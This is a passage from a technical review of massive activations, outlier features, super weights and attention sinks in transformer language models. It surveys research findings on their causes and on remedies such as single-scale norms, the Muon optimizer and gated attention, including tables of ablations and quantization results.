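Most developers want to keep the norms, because existing software for running models expects them. Park and colleagues therefore kept the division and removed only the separate scales. Their norm has a single learned number γ:

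SSNorm(x) = γ x / ‖x‖

The scale γ was fixed at first. A small value shrank the activations so much that early training slowed down, and a larger one made training unstable later, so γ was made a learned parameter.

The recipe, called Outlier-Safe Pre-Training, combines this norm with Muon and two learned d × d matrices, one after the embeddings and one before the head. The matrices are included because Adam still trains the embeddings. If Adam creates an outlier in one embedding coordinate, the first matrix can spread it over many coordinates before it enters the stream. Both matrices start orthogonal, and after training they can be multiplied into the embeddings and the head, which leaves a standard architecture.

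The table adds the norm and the matrices to the earlier comparison of optimizers, for models with 1.4 billion parameters trained on 100 billion tokens. The last column gives the perplexity with weights and activations rounded to 4 bits.

| Optimizer for the blocks | Single-scale norm | Extra matrices | Excess kurtosis | Perplexity | After rounding |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adam | no | no | 1,819 | 11.4 | about 100,000 |
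| Muon | no | no | 1,575 | 11.4 | 934 |
| Muon | no | yes | 703 | 12.3 | 100 |
| Muon | yes | no | 67 | 11.2 | 43 |
| Muon | yes | yes | 0.04 | 11.2 | 19 |

After Muon replaced Adam in the blocks, using a single scale in the norm removed 96 percent of the remaining excess kurtosis, while the matrices removed about 55 percent. Only the full recipe kept kurtosis near zero throughout training.

The ablation leaves out two informative runs. Adam with the new norm and the matrices would show whether Muon is needed at all. Using Muon for the embeddings, together with the new norm, would show whether the matrices only repair the effects of training the embeddings with Adam. The Adam baseline may also have unusually large outliers, because higher learning rates produce larger outliers and its rate was 0.005, five times what He and colleagues used at a similar size.

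Park and colleagues then trained two models on a trillion tokens, one with Adam and one with the full recipe. Kurtosis stayed low in the recipe model, which averaged 44.4 over ten benchmarks before rounding to 4 bits and 35.7 after. The Adam model averaged 45.9 before rounding and 26.5 after. The recipe model scored 1.5 points lower at full precision and 9.2 points higher at 4 bits, and its training was about 2 percent slower.

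### Shrinking the largest singular values

A model that already has outliers needs a different remedy. In *S2D*, Chavan, Lele and colleagues (2026) compared CLIP, SigLIP and SigLIP2, three vision models with the same architecture and progressively more pre-training. They measured activations inside the feed-forward blocks, not in the residual stream, and found larger outliers in each successive model.

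A weight matrix W is a sum of components σᵣuᵣvᵣᵀ, where σᵣ is a singular value and uᵣ and vᵣ are unit vectors. For an input x, output i is the sum of σᵣuᵢᵣ(vᵣ · x) over all components. Chavan and colleagues measured the share of the largest activation that comes from the three largest singular values, using the absolute value of each contribution. In layer 9, the share was 0.19 for CLIP, 0.14 for SigLIP and 0.99 for SigLIP2. In layer 1, it was below 0.1 for all three.

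The method adds a penalty during fine-tuning proportional to the sum of σᵣ³, where each σᵣ is a singular value. Ordinary weight decay shrinks every singular value by the same percentage, whereas this penalty shrinks a singular value of 10 ten times as fast, in percentage terms, as a singular value of 1. The penalty applies only where at most three components supply 95 percent of the largest activation, and the program recomputes the components every 100 steps.

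With the penalty, the largest activation in SigLIP2 was 60 in layer 5 and 615 in layer 9, compared with 176 and 1,166 after fine-tuning with AdamW alone. Both models scored 85.0 percent on ImageNet, a standard image-classification test, before rounding. After rounding with one 4-bit method, accuracy was 73.0 percent with the penalty and 65.6 percent without it.

Chavan and colleagues call large singular values the root cause of outliers, but they prove only that an output can't be longer than the largest singular value times the length of the input. Their figures suggest that the learned scale and offset in normalisation also contribute. In layer 9, the largest singular value was 7.9, so an activation of 1,166 requires an input of length at least about 148. A normalised vector with this model's 768 coordinates has length 28 before the learned scale and offset are applied. Unless the layer's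 own bias is very large, the scale and offset must have made the input several times longer.

Singular values also stay the same when the coordinates rotate. A large singular value explains the size of an output, but the output is concentrated in a few coordinates only if the corresponding left singular vector uᵣ is too. Fine-tuning SigLIP2 with Muon did not remove the outliers that AdamW had left. This is some evidence, from a vision model, that changing the optimizer after pre-training does not remove existing outliers.

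### Which combinations produce outliers

With Adam, every norm that these groups tried on the residual stream led to large outliers, with or without learned scales. Removing the norms from the stream, with the accompanying changes, is enough by itself to keep the outliers small. Gradient descent also keeps them small in the small transformers where researchers have tried it. SOAP nearly does, although it left a kurtosis of 16.7 with gated attention. OrthoAdam and Muon are not enough to keep outliers small while each coordinate has its own scale.

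Removing the separate channel scales reduces kurtosis far more when Adam is not the main optimiser. The reduction was about 40 percent in the models that Kaul and colleagues trained with Adam, and 96 percent in those that Park and colleagues trained mostly with Muon. The models and measures differ, but the pattern fits OrthoAdam's failures in models with separate scales.

Normalisation layers have their own effect on kurtosis, even in a network without attention. He and colleagues compared Adam with gradient descent on an image classifier, and adding normalisation layers raised kurtosis under both optimizers.

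Changing the norm and the optimiser together can have side effects that testing either change alone would miss. *Does Your Optimizer Care How You Normalize?* (2026) replaced the norms in billion-parameter models with Derf, a fixed S-shaped curve applied to each coordinate. Combining Derf with Muon raised the loss by an additional 0.66 after 1,000 steps, and a gentler curve removed about 80 percent of that increase. The experiment measured loss, not outliers, but it suggests that a replacement for the norm that works with AdamW may not work with Muon.

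Adding a penalty on large activations to the loss can reduce outliers without changing the architecture. *TWEO*, a CVPR 2026 paper, reports that one such term lowered the largest activations from over 10,000 to below 20. With the penalty, training entirely in 8-bit arithmetic, which otherwise collapsed, performed about as well as 16-bit training and ran 36 percent faster.

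## How a network produces a massive activation and removes it

Researchers can trace a massive activation in a trained model to the weights that create it. One or two early feed-forward blocks usually produce the whole value, and setting a single weight in one of these blocks to zero can ruin the model.

### One token's path through the layers

Shangwen Sun et al. tracked the largest coordinates of the residual stream and recorded what each block added. They number attention and feed-forward blocks in one sequence, with odd numbers for attention and even numbers for feed-forward, so a model with 32 layers has 64 blocks.

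| Model | Number of blocks | Blocks that add the spike | Blocks that cancel it |
|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA2-7B | 64 | 4 | 62 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 56 | 8, 10 | 54, 55 |
| Qwen3-8B | 72 | 14 | 70, 72 |

In LLaMA2-7B, the first token's vector has an ordinary size until block 4, the feed-forward block of layer 2. This block adds extreme values to a few coordinates, which we call the spike coordinates. Wang, Zhang and Salzmann (2025) found in *Demystifying Singular Defects in Large Language Models* that the average length of a first token's vector rises from 3.5 to 932 across this block.

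Blocks only add to the stream, so the spike stays until a later block adds values that cancel it. The middle blocks write to the spike coordinates too, but in amounts 100 to 1,000 times smaller than the spike. Near the end, block 62 writes values of about the same size as the spike but with the opposite sign, and the sum returns to the ordinary range.

The direction of the vector hardly changes in between. Wang and colleagues collected all vectors longer than 500 from every layer of LLaMA2-7B, over 1,000 passages of text. The average angle between two of them was 3.1 degrees.

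### The feed-forward block as a quadratic amplifier

Most current models use a gated feed-forward block, which has three matrices instead of two:

y = D (SiLU(A h) ⊙ (B h))

Here h is the normalised input, and ⊙ multiplies two vectors entry by entry. Hidden unit j uses row aⱼ of the gate matrix A and row bⱼ of B, and column j of D determines what the unit writes to the stream. The function SiLU(z) = z / (1 + e⁻ᶻ) is close to z when z is large and positive, and close to 0 when z is large and negative.

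Shangwen Sun et al. observed that SiLU changes its input very little for spiking tokens in LLaMA2-7B. If we replace SiLU(z) with z, we can derive the size of the spike in four steps.

1. Hidden unit j holds the product of two dot products, (aⱼ · h)(bⱼ · h).
2. Coordinate k of the output is the sum of Dₖⱼ(aⱼ · h)(bⱼ · h) over all hidden units. This equals hᵀQₖh, where Qₖ is the sum of the matrices Dₖⱼaⱼbⱼᵀ.
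3. Since hᵀQₖh = hᵀQₖᵀh, we can use the symmetric matrix Sₖ = (Qₖ + Qₖᵀ) / 2 instead. It has real eigenvalues λ₁, λ₂, … and perpendicular unit eigenvectors s₁, s₂, …, so yₖ = λ₁(s₁ · h)² + λ₂(s₂ · h)² + …
4. If one eigenvalue λ, with eigenvector s, is far larger than the rest, then yₖ ≈ λ(s · h)². With the learned scale folded away, h has length √d, so this is λ d cos²θ, where θ is the angle between h and s. (The paper's own last line leaves out the squares.)

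In LLaMA2-7B, only the spike coordinates have matrices Sₖ with one eigenvalue that is orders of magnitude larger than the others. These matrices also share nearly the same leading eigenvector, the trigger direction. This is because, for each spike coordinate, D has unusually large entries at certain hidden units, and the rows aⱼ and bⱼ of those units are almost parallel.

A block with four input coordinates and one hidden unit shows the effect. The unit's two rows are both (2, 2, 2, 2), and it writes to two spike coordinates with weights 5 and −3. The trigger direction is (0.5, 0.5, 0.5, 0.5). All inputs in the table have length 2, as RMSNorm requires for d = 4.

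| Input h | s · h | Hidden unit | Output |
|---|---|---|---|
| (1, 1, −1, −1) | 0 | 0 × 0 = 0 | 0 and 0 |
| (1, 1, 1, −1) | 1 | 4 × 4 = 16 | 80 and −48 |
| (1, 1, 1, 1) | 2 | 8 × 8 = 64 | 320 and −192 |

Doubling the alignment with the trigger quadruples the output. The two spike coordinates grow in a fixed ratio of 5 to −3, which matches the nearly constant ratios that Shangwen Sun et al. observed in real models.

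The approximation fails for the opposite input, (−1, −1, −1, −1). The quadratic formula gives 320 again, but SiLU turns the gate's −8 into about −0.003, so the real output is only about 0.1. The amplifier therefore works in only one direction along the trigger axis.

### Why the first token sets it off

The first token can attend only to itself, so its attention weight is exactly 1 in every head, whatever the query and key are. Attention therefore multiplies the token's normalised vector by a single matrix, formed from the value and output matrices, that is the same for every text.

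Shangwen Sun et al. argue that this matrix turns almost any first token towards the trigger, which would explain why more than 98 percent of the vocabulary spikes in first position. Most of the exceptions are rare characters from scripts with little training text. Their embeddings are still close to the random values they had before training.

Wang and colleagues had located the trigger in LLaMA2-7B by another method. They fitted a linear map to the feed-forward block of layer 2 and took the input direction that the map stretches most. Tokens in the first position had a component of about 1.5 along this direction, and the same tokens in the second position had much less. Removing this component just before the block prevented the massive activation, but the model then produced random text.

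### Why a full stop can do the same

Shangwen Sun et al. attribute the massive activations of delimiters to the learned scales of the early norms. The embeddings of these tokens are nearly parallel to the vector of scales, so the norm multiplies their largest coordinates by its largest scales. For example, scales of (3, 1) turn (3, 1) into (9, 1) and (1, 3) into (3, 3). Both inputs have the same length, but the first output is more than twice as long as the second. They argue that this greater length makes the delimiter attend mostly to itself in many heads, so attention again approximates a fixed linear map.

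Wang and colleagues' results suggest that delimiters depend less on attention. They removed every attention block from LLaMA2-7B and fed it each token of the vocabulary separately. The tokens with the five longest vectors after layer 2 included the full stop, its Chinese equivalent, the line break and the start-of-text marker. These tokens can evidently reach the trigger without attending to themselves or anything else.

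Attention still matters for delimiters, because LLaMA2-7B usually produces a massive activation only at the first full stop in a text. Without attention, the model would process every full stop identically. Attention must therefore prevent the later ones from triggering one.

### The gating channel

*Massive Activation Gating Channel in Large Language Models* (Mao, Chen and colleagues, 2026) proposes a simpler trigger, a single coordinate of the input to the feed-forward block. In LLaMA-3.2-1B, this is channel 894. In one five-token example, its value was 8.8 for the first token and between −0.8 and 1.1 for the others. The first token's other channels were all below 2 in absolute value. The block turned this moderate input into output values of about 400.

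To test whether the channel causes the spike, Mao and colleagues filled the block's input with random numbers from a heavy-tailed distribution. The output had massive activations when they swapped the largest number into channel 894, but not when they swapped it into channel 0 or 1742. Making the tail heavier, which gave channel 894 a larger value, raised the largest output from about 40 to about 400.

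Their explanation does not need SiLU to leave every hidden unit unchanged. Suppose channel i of the input has a very large value x. The two dot products for hidden unit j are then approximately x aⱼᵢ and x bⱼᵢ, since the other channels matter little. If x aⱼᵢ is positive, SiLU passes it on almost unchanged and the unit holds about x² aⱼᵢbⱼᵢ. If it is negative, SiLU reduces it to nearly zero. The output is therefore approximately

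y ≈ x² × (the sum of aⱼᵢbⱼᵢ × column j of D, over the units with an open gate).

In LLaMA-3.2-1B, hidden unit 1417 accounts for 99.98 percent of the squared coefficients in this sum. Its column in D is large in only a few coordinates, the spike coordinates.

Mao and colleagues examined six models. They also tested Shangwen Sun et al.'s assumption by comparing the gate values before and after SiLU. If SiLU left the values unchanged, the cosine similarity and the ratio of lengths would both be 1.

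| Model | Gating channel | Sign that triggers the spike | Dominant hidden units | Cosine | Length ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA-2-7B | 310 | + | 10411, 7890 | 0.97 | 0.81 |
| DeepSeek-R1-8B | 717 | + | 2427, 198 | 0.92 | 0.77 |
| LLaMA-3.2-1B | 894 | + | 1417 | 0.86 | 0.62 |
| Ministral-3-3B | 2 | − | 0, 2 | 0.79 | 0.79 |
| QwQ-32B | 4626 | − | 11696, 1368 | 0.30 | 0.12 |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | 1395 | − | 5601, 3295, 3750 | 0.23 | 0.16 |

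They conclude that only LLaMA-2-7B approximately satisfies the assumption. DeepSeek-R1-8B comes close, so the cutoff is a matter of judgement, but the two Qwen-based models clearly don't satisfy it.

This failure only partly undermines the quadratic account. The test covers all hidden units, including those with negative gates, which lower both figures but contribute almost nothing to the spike. The problem is that the matrix Qₖ includes hidden units that SiLU has switched off. Without them, the remaining units still give a quadratic form. Under both accounts, therefore, a few hidden units produce the spike, it grows roughly with the square of the trigger, and the columns of D determine where it appears.

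### Is the trigger a coordinate?

Shangwen Sun et al. describe the trigger as a direction, which could involve many coordinates, while Mao and colleagues describe it as a single coordinate. Both would be right if the direction lay along one axis. Measuring the angle between the leading eigenvector and the gating channel's axis would show how closely the two align.

The swapping experiment supports the idea that a single coordinate triggers the spike in LLaMA-3.2-1B, although it tested only two of the 2,047 other channels as controls. Another experiment by the same group suggests that other channels contribute too. They fed the model ten sentences and replaced the first token's value in channel 894, which averaged 8.8, with a range of other values. In the next layer, the first token normally receives 89 percent of the attention, a side effect of the spike that the next section covers. Setting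 the channel to zero should have lowered this share if the channel were the entire trigger, but the share stayed the same. It began to fall only when the channel's value was below about −2.5, and it was about 46 percent at values of −7.5 and below.

The evidence from the other five models is harder to judge. The search picks the channel in which the first and second tokens differ most, so it returns exactly one channel for any model. Mao and colleagues acknowledge that in a few models the effect is spread over several channels or columns. The trigger probably depends heavily on one coordinate, but not on that coordinate alone.

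A trigger that lies close to a coordinate axis, even if not exactly on it, is a second sign of a privileged basis. The amplifier would work equally well in a rotated copy of the model, so its mechanism does not explain why the trigger and the spike lie near axes. In LLaMA2-7B, the block responds to coordinate 310 and writes its largest values to coordinates 1415 and 2533, so training has favored particular coordinates in both the block's input and its output. Mao and colleagues do not explain how training selects the gating channel. The coordinate-wise optimizer and the learned scales are plausible causes, but no experiment has tested their effect on the trigger itself.

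### One layer, and the norm inside it

Shi, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *A Single Layer to Explain Them All*, focus on the norm before the feed-forward block. They trace the spike in Qwen3-4B to layer 7, which they call the Massive Emergence Layer. The spike appeared there for questions, math problems and running text, with inputs ranging from about 10 to more than 1,000 tokens.

Up to layer 6, the norm's outputs for the first token and the other tokens were similar in length. In layer 7, the first token's output was much longer because its large coordinates were in the dimensions with the largest learned scales, as in the delimiter example. The feed-forward block then amplified it further.

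Shi and colleagues removed each part of layer 7 in turn. Without the feed-forward block, large values still appeared in the middle layers but faded in deeper ones. Without the norm, the spike lasted but was much smaller. Removing the norm does not isolate the effect of its learned scales, because it also removes the division by the vector's length.

Learned scales can't be essential for a spike. The norms in the first OLMo models have none, yet *The Super Weight in Large Language Models* (Yu, Wang and colleagues, 2024) reports massive activations in both the 1-billion and 7-billion-parameter versions. In some models, more than one layer builds the spike. Qwen2.5-7B builds it in layers 4 and 5, and Wang and colleagues found several such layers in Phi3-Medium.

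### How the late blocks cancel the spike

The cancelling block in LLaMA2-7B uses the same kind of amplifier as the block that creates the spike. Shangwen Sun et al. found unusually large matrices Qₖ only in these two blocks. When the token reaches block 62, its normalised vector consists almost entirely of the spike coordinates, so it is nearly the same for every text and can reliably trigger the cancellation.

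The amount that this block subtracts can hardly depend on the size of the spike, because the block reads the vector after RMSNorm has rescaled it. Suppose a vector with 4,096 coordinates has spikes of 2,000 and 1,000 and values of about 0.2 elsewhere. RMSNorm turns these into about 57, 29 and 0.006. If the spikes were 1,800 and 900, RMSNorm would still give about 57 and 29, and the block would write nearly the same values. A single block can therefore cancel the spike only because the spike's size varies so little between texts. Where two or more blocks subtract the spike, as in Qwen3-8B, the later ones could remove what is left over.

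Wang and colleagues describe the cancellation with a linear approximation. If a layer adds Rx to the residual stream vector x and the result is close to zero, then Rx ≈ −x, so x must be close to an eigenvector of R with a negative eigenvalue. They found such an eigenvector in layer 31 of LLaMA2-7B, close to the direction of the spike. Their approximation leaves out the division in RMSNorm, so it predicts the direction of the layer's update better than its size.

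Shi and colleagues report that Qwen3-4B produces massive activations in the first token a second time, in its last two layers, but they do not explain why. The second set may be the values that cancel the first. In the larger Qwen3-8B, the feed-forward blocks of the last two layers do the cancelling, and a block must write values as large as the spike to remove it. Anyone measuring the blocks' outputs instead of the stream would see those values as new spikes.

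### Super weights

If one hidden unit supplies most of a spike, the weight Dₖⱼ that connects it to the spike coordinate should be extremely important. In 2024, Yu and colleagues found such weights and called them super weights. They located them with a single forward pass. In the layer that creates the spike, D has one extreme input value and one extreme output value. The position of the input value gives the weight's column, and the position of the output value gives its row. Most models had one to three super weights, and Phi-3-mini had six.

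In LLaMA2-7B, the super weight is at row 2533 and column 7890 of the matrix D in layer 2. Row 2533 is one of the two spike coordinates that Mingjie Sun et al. reported, and column 7890 belongs to one of the two dominant hidden units that Mao and colleagues found later. Three groups using different methods therefore found the same part of the network.

Yu and colleagues set the super weight of the first-generation Llama-7B to zero, then measured the model's average accuracy on seven benchmarks and its perplexity on Wikipedia text.

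| Change | Accuracy (%) | Perplexity |
|---|---|---|
| None | 70.1 | 5.67 |
| Delete the 7,000 largest other weights | 69.2 | 6.08 |
| Delete the super weight | 35.1 | 1,211 |
| Delete the super weight, then restore the spike | 50.1 | 721 |

Deleting the super weight reduced the spike by 75 percent, so other weights supply the remaining quarter. Restoring the spike by hand recovered less than half of the lost accuracy. The super weight acts on every token, including those without a spike, and losing these smaller effects probably accounts for much of the remaining damage.

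Removing the super weight made the model assign more probability to common function words and punctuation. The probability of "the" roughly doubled, and that of a comma rose about tenfold. After "Summer is hot. Winter is", the original model gave "cold" a probability of 81 percent. Without the super weight, the most likely next word was "the", at 9 percent.

Subramanian, Akinfaderin and Sehwag (2026), in *Super Weights in LLMs and the Failure of Selective Training*, repeated the deletion with the published positions, and all five models collapsed. In OLMo-1B, perplexity rose from 13 to 47,951, and accuracy on a four-choice science test fell from 61 to 27 percent, close to chance. OLMo-7B had a similar rise in perplexity, but its accuracy fell only from 73 to 60 percent.

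No published super weight positions were available for five other models, including Llama-3.2-1B, Qwen2.5-1.5B and Gemma-2-9B, so Subramanian and colleagues instead deleted the two largest weights they found in the D matrices. This had no effect, and they infer that not every model depends on super weights. But Yu and colleagues had shown that a super weight need not be among the largest weights, so the test may have missed them. For Llama-3.2-1B and Qwen2.5-1.5B, the columns that Mao and colleagues identified would be a better place to look for super weights.

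Training only the largest weights also harms accuracy. When Subramanian and colleagues trained between 100 and 8,192 of them in OLMo-1B and froze everything else, accuracy on the science test dropped to about 25 percent, which is chance. Training 4,096 randomly chosen weights in the same matrices instead raised accuracy from 61 to 64 percent. Moderately changing a super weight alone does much less harm, and Yu and colleagues found that enlarging it somewhat improved accuracy slightly.

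*Rethinking the Role of Tensor Decompositions in Post-Training LLM Compression* (2026) reports that fine-tuning LLaMA2-7B with LoRA, which trains a low-rank addition to a frozen matrix, restored the super weight to within 0.0001 of its original value. *Superweight Surgery*, a forum post, describes a different outcome in OLMo-1B, where a super weight was set to zero and a small patch was trained around it. The patch spread the missing weight's effect over many other weights instead of recreating it, so at least in that model, the repair did not depend on a single decisive weight.

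## What massive activations do for attention

A token with a massive activation has almost the same normalised vector in every text. Many attention heads give this token most of their weight, which makes it an attention sink. These heads can then add almost nothing to the residual stream.

### Why softmax leads to sinks

Softmax divides the exponential of each score by the sum of all the exponentials, so an attention head's weights always sum to 1 and none of them can be exactly zero. Suppose a head matches each closing bracket to its opening bracket. When the current token isn't a closing bracket, the head has nothing useful to add, but it must still attend to something. It avoids adding noise if nearly all of its weight falls on a token whose value vector is small.

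Attention sinks on the first token are very common. Kaul and colleagues found in 2024 that the first token received 52 percent of all attention in GPT2-Medium. It was the most attended token for 76 percent of head-query pairs, and for up to 98 percent in other models. The sink forms there because the first token is the only one that every token can attend to. When the team let the first ten tokens in a GPT-2-style model attend to each other freely, a sink still formed, but on the fifth token.

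*Attention Sinks Are Provably Necessary in Softmax Transformers* (2026) studies a simple task in which a head should respond only at a trigger token. It proves that a softmax head that solves the task must attend to a sink at all other positions. ReLU attention can give every token a weight of zero, and a model that used it learned the task about as well without a sink.

### How a spike becomes a fixed key

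In a trained model, the massive activation makes the first token easy for a head to find:

1. RMSNorm leaves almost nothing of the token's vector but the spike. In the earlier example, spikes of 2,000 and 1,000 become 57 and 29, and values of 0.2 become 0.006.
2. The spike coordinates keep nearly the same ratio in every text, so the normalised vector is nearly constant. Shangwen Sun et al. found that spiking tokens in LLaMA2-7B had different directions before the block that creates the spike and almost identical ones after it.
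3. The key is the key matrix times this vector. It is therefore approximately 57 times one column of the matrix plus 29 times another, whatever the text.
4. A head can learn queries that match this fixed key. Mingjie Sun et al. found that scores between ordinary tokens in LLaMA2-7B were mostly negative, while scores for the spiking tokens were slightly positive.

For example, if the sink has a score of 1 and 100 ordinary tokens have a score of −5 each, the sink gets 80 percent of the weight. If one more token is relevant and has a score of 4, it takes 94 percent and the sink drops to 5 percent. The attention the sink receives therefore depends on the text, even though its key is constant.

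The value vector is nearly constant too, for the same reason. In LLaMA2-7B, the sinks added almost the same vector to the attention output of every later token.

Bondarenko, Nagel and Blankevoort (2023), in *Quantizable Transformers*, had already proposed that the outliers come from attention heads that have nothing to add to the residual stream. In BERT, more than 97 percent of the outliers they counted were on separator tokens, full stops and commas. The head they examined gave these tokens nearly all its weight, and their value vectors were small, so its output was small. Softmax gives an exact zero only if the difference between scores is infinite. Since normalisation limits the size of a head's input, the preceding feed-forward block has to write an extreme value to produce a large difference. Softmax always passes back some gradient, so training keeps pushing the scores apart.

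This explains why the values grow, but training should push them up less once the spike dominates its vector, because raising the spike further then hardly changes what the head receives after normalisation.

### Setting the values to zero or to their mean

In 2024 Mingjie Sun et al. tested how much two models depend on massive activations by changing them once, in the layer where they first appear, and letting the rest of the model run normally. LLaMA2-7B has at most four of these activations in a text. When they replaced the activations with means, they computed those means from 100 other texts. They measured perplexity on Wikipedia text and averaged accuracy over five benchmarks.

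| Change | 7B perplexity | 7B accuracy | 13B perplexity | 13B accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 5.47 | 68.95% | 4.88 | 71.94% |
| Set to zero | infinite | 36.75% | 5,729 | 37.50% |
| Set to their mean | 5.47 | 68.94% | 4.88 | 71.92% |

Setting the same number of ordinary values to zero did no harm. Mingjie Sun et al. concluded that massive activations act as fixed biases, constants that the model needs but that carry no information about the text.

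The result of replacing the values with their means is convincing evidence that they are constants. The result of setting them to zero is harder to interpret, because zeroing does more than remove a constant. Without the spike, RMSNorm scales the token's ordinary coordinates to about 1 instead of about 0.006. Later layers then receive a full-sized vector that depends on the text, at a position where they have always received a fixed one. The collapse after zeroing shows that a trained model relies on the spike, but testing whether a model has to develop one requires training experiments.

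Mingjie Sun et al. trained a GPT-2 model in which each attention head had an extra learned key and value that belonged to no token. The model performed as well as ordinary GPT-2, put most of its attention on the learned pair, and had no massive activations. Massive activations still appeared when they instead added a learned token to the start of every text or a learned constant to each head's output.

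That last failure counts against the simplest version of the bias account. If heads needed only a constant, adding one should have been enough. The learned key also lets the head vary how much of the constant it uses, and this seems to be what matters.

Mingjie Sun et al. also found massive activations in some vision transformers, where every token can attend to every other. These activations occur on different patches in different images. In the largest DINOv2 model with registers (extra learned tokens), they all occur on one register. When the team replaced the register vectors in every layer with their averages over 10,000 images, accuracy changed by at most 0.2 percentage points in four model sizes.

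### Separating spikes from sinks

Shangwen Sun et al. tested whether spikes and sinks depend on each other by training a 7-billion-parameter Llama-style model on 100 billion tokens, then repeating the run with one change at a time. Their sink ratio is the share of heads in which some token in the first half of the text receives more than 30 percent of the attention on average.

| Change | Sink ratio | Largest value | Perplexity |
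|---|---|---|---|
| None | 46.0% | 3,818 | 10.1 |
| Sandwich norm | 44.7% | 520 | 9.8 |
| Sandwich norm, normalising only queries and keys at the input | 42.0% | 92 | 10.0 |
| DynamicTanh | 61.0% | 153 | 10.0 |
| No weight decay | 33.8% | 12,275 | 10.4 |
| Adam's β₂ lowered from 0.95 to 0.9 | 49.0% | 2,832 | 10.1 |
| Adam's β₂ raised to 0.999 | 20.9% | 1,855 | 10.7 |
| Twice as many training tokens | 63.3% | 1,848 | 9.5 |
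| Head dimension 8 instead of 128 | 4.1% | 291 | 11.3 |
| Loss only on positions 1,024 to 4,096 | 13.0% | 38,470 | 10.1 |

Sandwich norm adds a second RMSNorm at the output of each block, which limits how much the block can write to the stream. DynamicTanh replaces the norm with an S-shaped function of each coordinate, γ tanh(αx) + β, so one huge coordinate can no longer shrink the others. Both changes cut the largest value by more than 85 percent, but the sinks remained. In the DynamicTanh model the sink was still the first token, so the model must have made that token recognisable in some other way.

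The last row shows the reverse, with huge spikes and few sinks. Shangwen Sun et al. take this as evidence that sinks mainly help heads ignore distant tokens when nearby ones are enough, a need that arises in training on short contexts. But they measured the sink ratio on 64-token texts, and this model was never trained to make predictions at such early positions, so the low ratio may partly be a result of the short test texts.

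Without weight decay, the spike tripled and the sink ratio fell. This fits the chain above, in which further growth has no effect once the spike dominates its vector. Raising β₂ to 0.999 reduced both the spike and the sink ratio and made the model worse. Doubling the training text halved the spike but produced more sinks and a better model. The size of the spike therefore predicts neither the number of sinks nor the quality of the model. Head dimension matters far more for sinks, probably because a small head has too few dimensions to keep the sink's key separate from the other keys.

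The column of largest values does not separate massive activations from outlier dimensions, so it is unclear which of the two accounts for the 520 left under sandwich norm. But other work also finds sinks without large spikes. *What Makes Position Zero Special?* (2026) reports models with strong sinks and much shorter vectors in the residual stream. *Do New Attention Mechanisms Actually Fix Attention Sinks at Million-Token Context?* (2026) tested a design that replaces the stream's sum with a weighted average of earlier outputs. The mean largest value fell from 97.9 to 38.9, while the share of attention on sinks rose from 0.183 to 0.202. Part of the fall in the largest value follows directly from the design, since a weighted average can't exceed its largest term.

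Shi and colleagues argue that massive activations, not softmax, cause attention sinks. They observed that sinks appear only in layers after the massive activations emerge. This supports their explanation for models trained in the usual way, but the sandwich-norm and DynamicTanh runs show that sinks can form without massive activations.

### Remedies that let a head do nothing

If sinks are a workaround for softmax, a head that can switch itself off should not need one. Bondarenko and colleagues tried two ways of allowing this in 2023. Clipped softmax stretches the weights slightly and cuts them off at 0 and 1:

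weight = clip(1.03 × softmax − 0.03, 0, 1)

Every attention weight below about 0.029 becomes exactly zero, and a clipped weight passes back no gradient. In BERT-base, clipping lowered the largest attention output from 735 to 21.5 and slightly improved perplexity. In a 125-million-parameter OPT model, clipping made perplexity worse and raised kurtosis from 1,778 to 19,728, which the team could not explain.

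The other method, gated attention, multiplies a head's output by a number between 0 and 1 that the model computes from the current token. It worked in both models. In OPT, the largest activation fell from 340 to 8.7, and in the version with 1.3 billion parameters it fell from 428 to 67.

Softmax-1 adds 1 to the softmax denominator, which has the same effect as adding a token with a score of 0 and a value vector of zero. In Kaul and colleagues' 130-million-parameter GPT-2 models, it reduced the share of cases in which the first token was the most attended from 53 to 2 percent. The largest activation fell from 7,018 to 1,134 on the first token, but only from 1,015 to 968 on the other tokens. Softmax-1 removed the sinks and most of the first-token spike, but left the outlier dimensions. Mingjie Sun et al. concluded that the same change does not eliminate massive activations, possibly because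 they plotted the largest activations without separating the first token from the rest.

Researchers have since added gates to large models. *Gated Attention for Large Language Models* (2025) reports no attention sinks in gated models trained on 3.5 trillion tokens. *A Unified View of Attention and Residual Sinks* (Qiu, Huang and colleagues, 2026) reports that the gated model Qwen3-Next has weaker sinks than other models and a largest activation value of only 38.5.

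The gate has to depend on the text. When Shangwen Sun et al. computed a gate for each channel or head from the current vector, the sink ratio fell to about 5 percent and the largest value to about 200, without worsening perplexity. Learned gates that were the same for every token left the sink ratio above 41 percent and the largest value near 1,900. Gates that depended only on the token's position did no better. These results agree with the failure of the added constant in GPT-2.

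The gate's position also matters. *Do New Attention Mechanisms Actually Fix Attention Sinks at Million-Token Context?* cites an experiment with a gate on the value vectors instead of the head's output. The largest activation dropped from 1,053 to 125, but the first token still received 29.7 percent of the attention.

OpenAI's gpt-oss models have a learned sink term in the softmax denominator. Qiu and colleagues report that sinks and massive activations have disappeared from the real tokens of gpt-oss. But Chen and colleagues measured a peak activation of about 43,000 in gpt-oss-20b. The two teams may have tested different models, since Qiu and colleagues do not say which size they examined. They may also have treated the first token differently. DeepSeek-V4 has a learned sink term too, but *Attention Sink Forges Native MoE in Attention Layers* (2026) notes that its first token can still receive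 substantial attention.

| Remedy | Removes sinks on real tokens | Removes spikes |
|---|---|---|
| Softmax-1 | yes | mostly |
| Gate on the head's output, computed from the current vector | yes | yes |
| Gate on the values | no | mostly |
| Learned key and value in each head | mostly | yes, in GPT-2 |
| Learned sink term | yes in gpt-oss, partly in DeepSeek-V4 | disputed |
| Sandwich norm or DynamicTanh | no | mostly |

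Changing the optimizer is probably not enough to eliminate attention sinks. In Kaul and colleagues' models with ordinary softmax, replacing Adam with OrthoAdam only reduced how often the first token received the most attention, from 53 to 42 percent of cases. However, the survey *Attention Sink in Transformers* (2026) credits Outlier-Safe Pre-Training, which is built on Muon and a single-scale norm, with eliminating both sinks and outliers.

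### A useful bias or an accident of design?

Mingjie Sun et al. regard massive activations as biases necessary for the model to function. Shangwen Sun et al. call them an artifact of the pre-norm design, in which blocks read a normalised copy of the stream but can add outputs of any size to the stream itself. Qiu et al. also consider outliers useful, and argue that they are essential for stable training because they let the model rescale everything else through normalisation.

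The evidence comes from models with 2 billion parameters. In an ordinary model, capping all values in the residual stream at 100 made training diverge, while a cap of 1,000 let it finish with a loss 0.006 higher. In a model with gated attention, even a cap of 10 raised the loss by only 0.003. Massive activations were therefore important to the ordinary model, but largely dispensable once attention heads had a gate.

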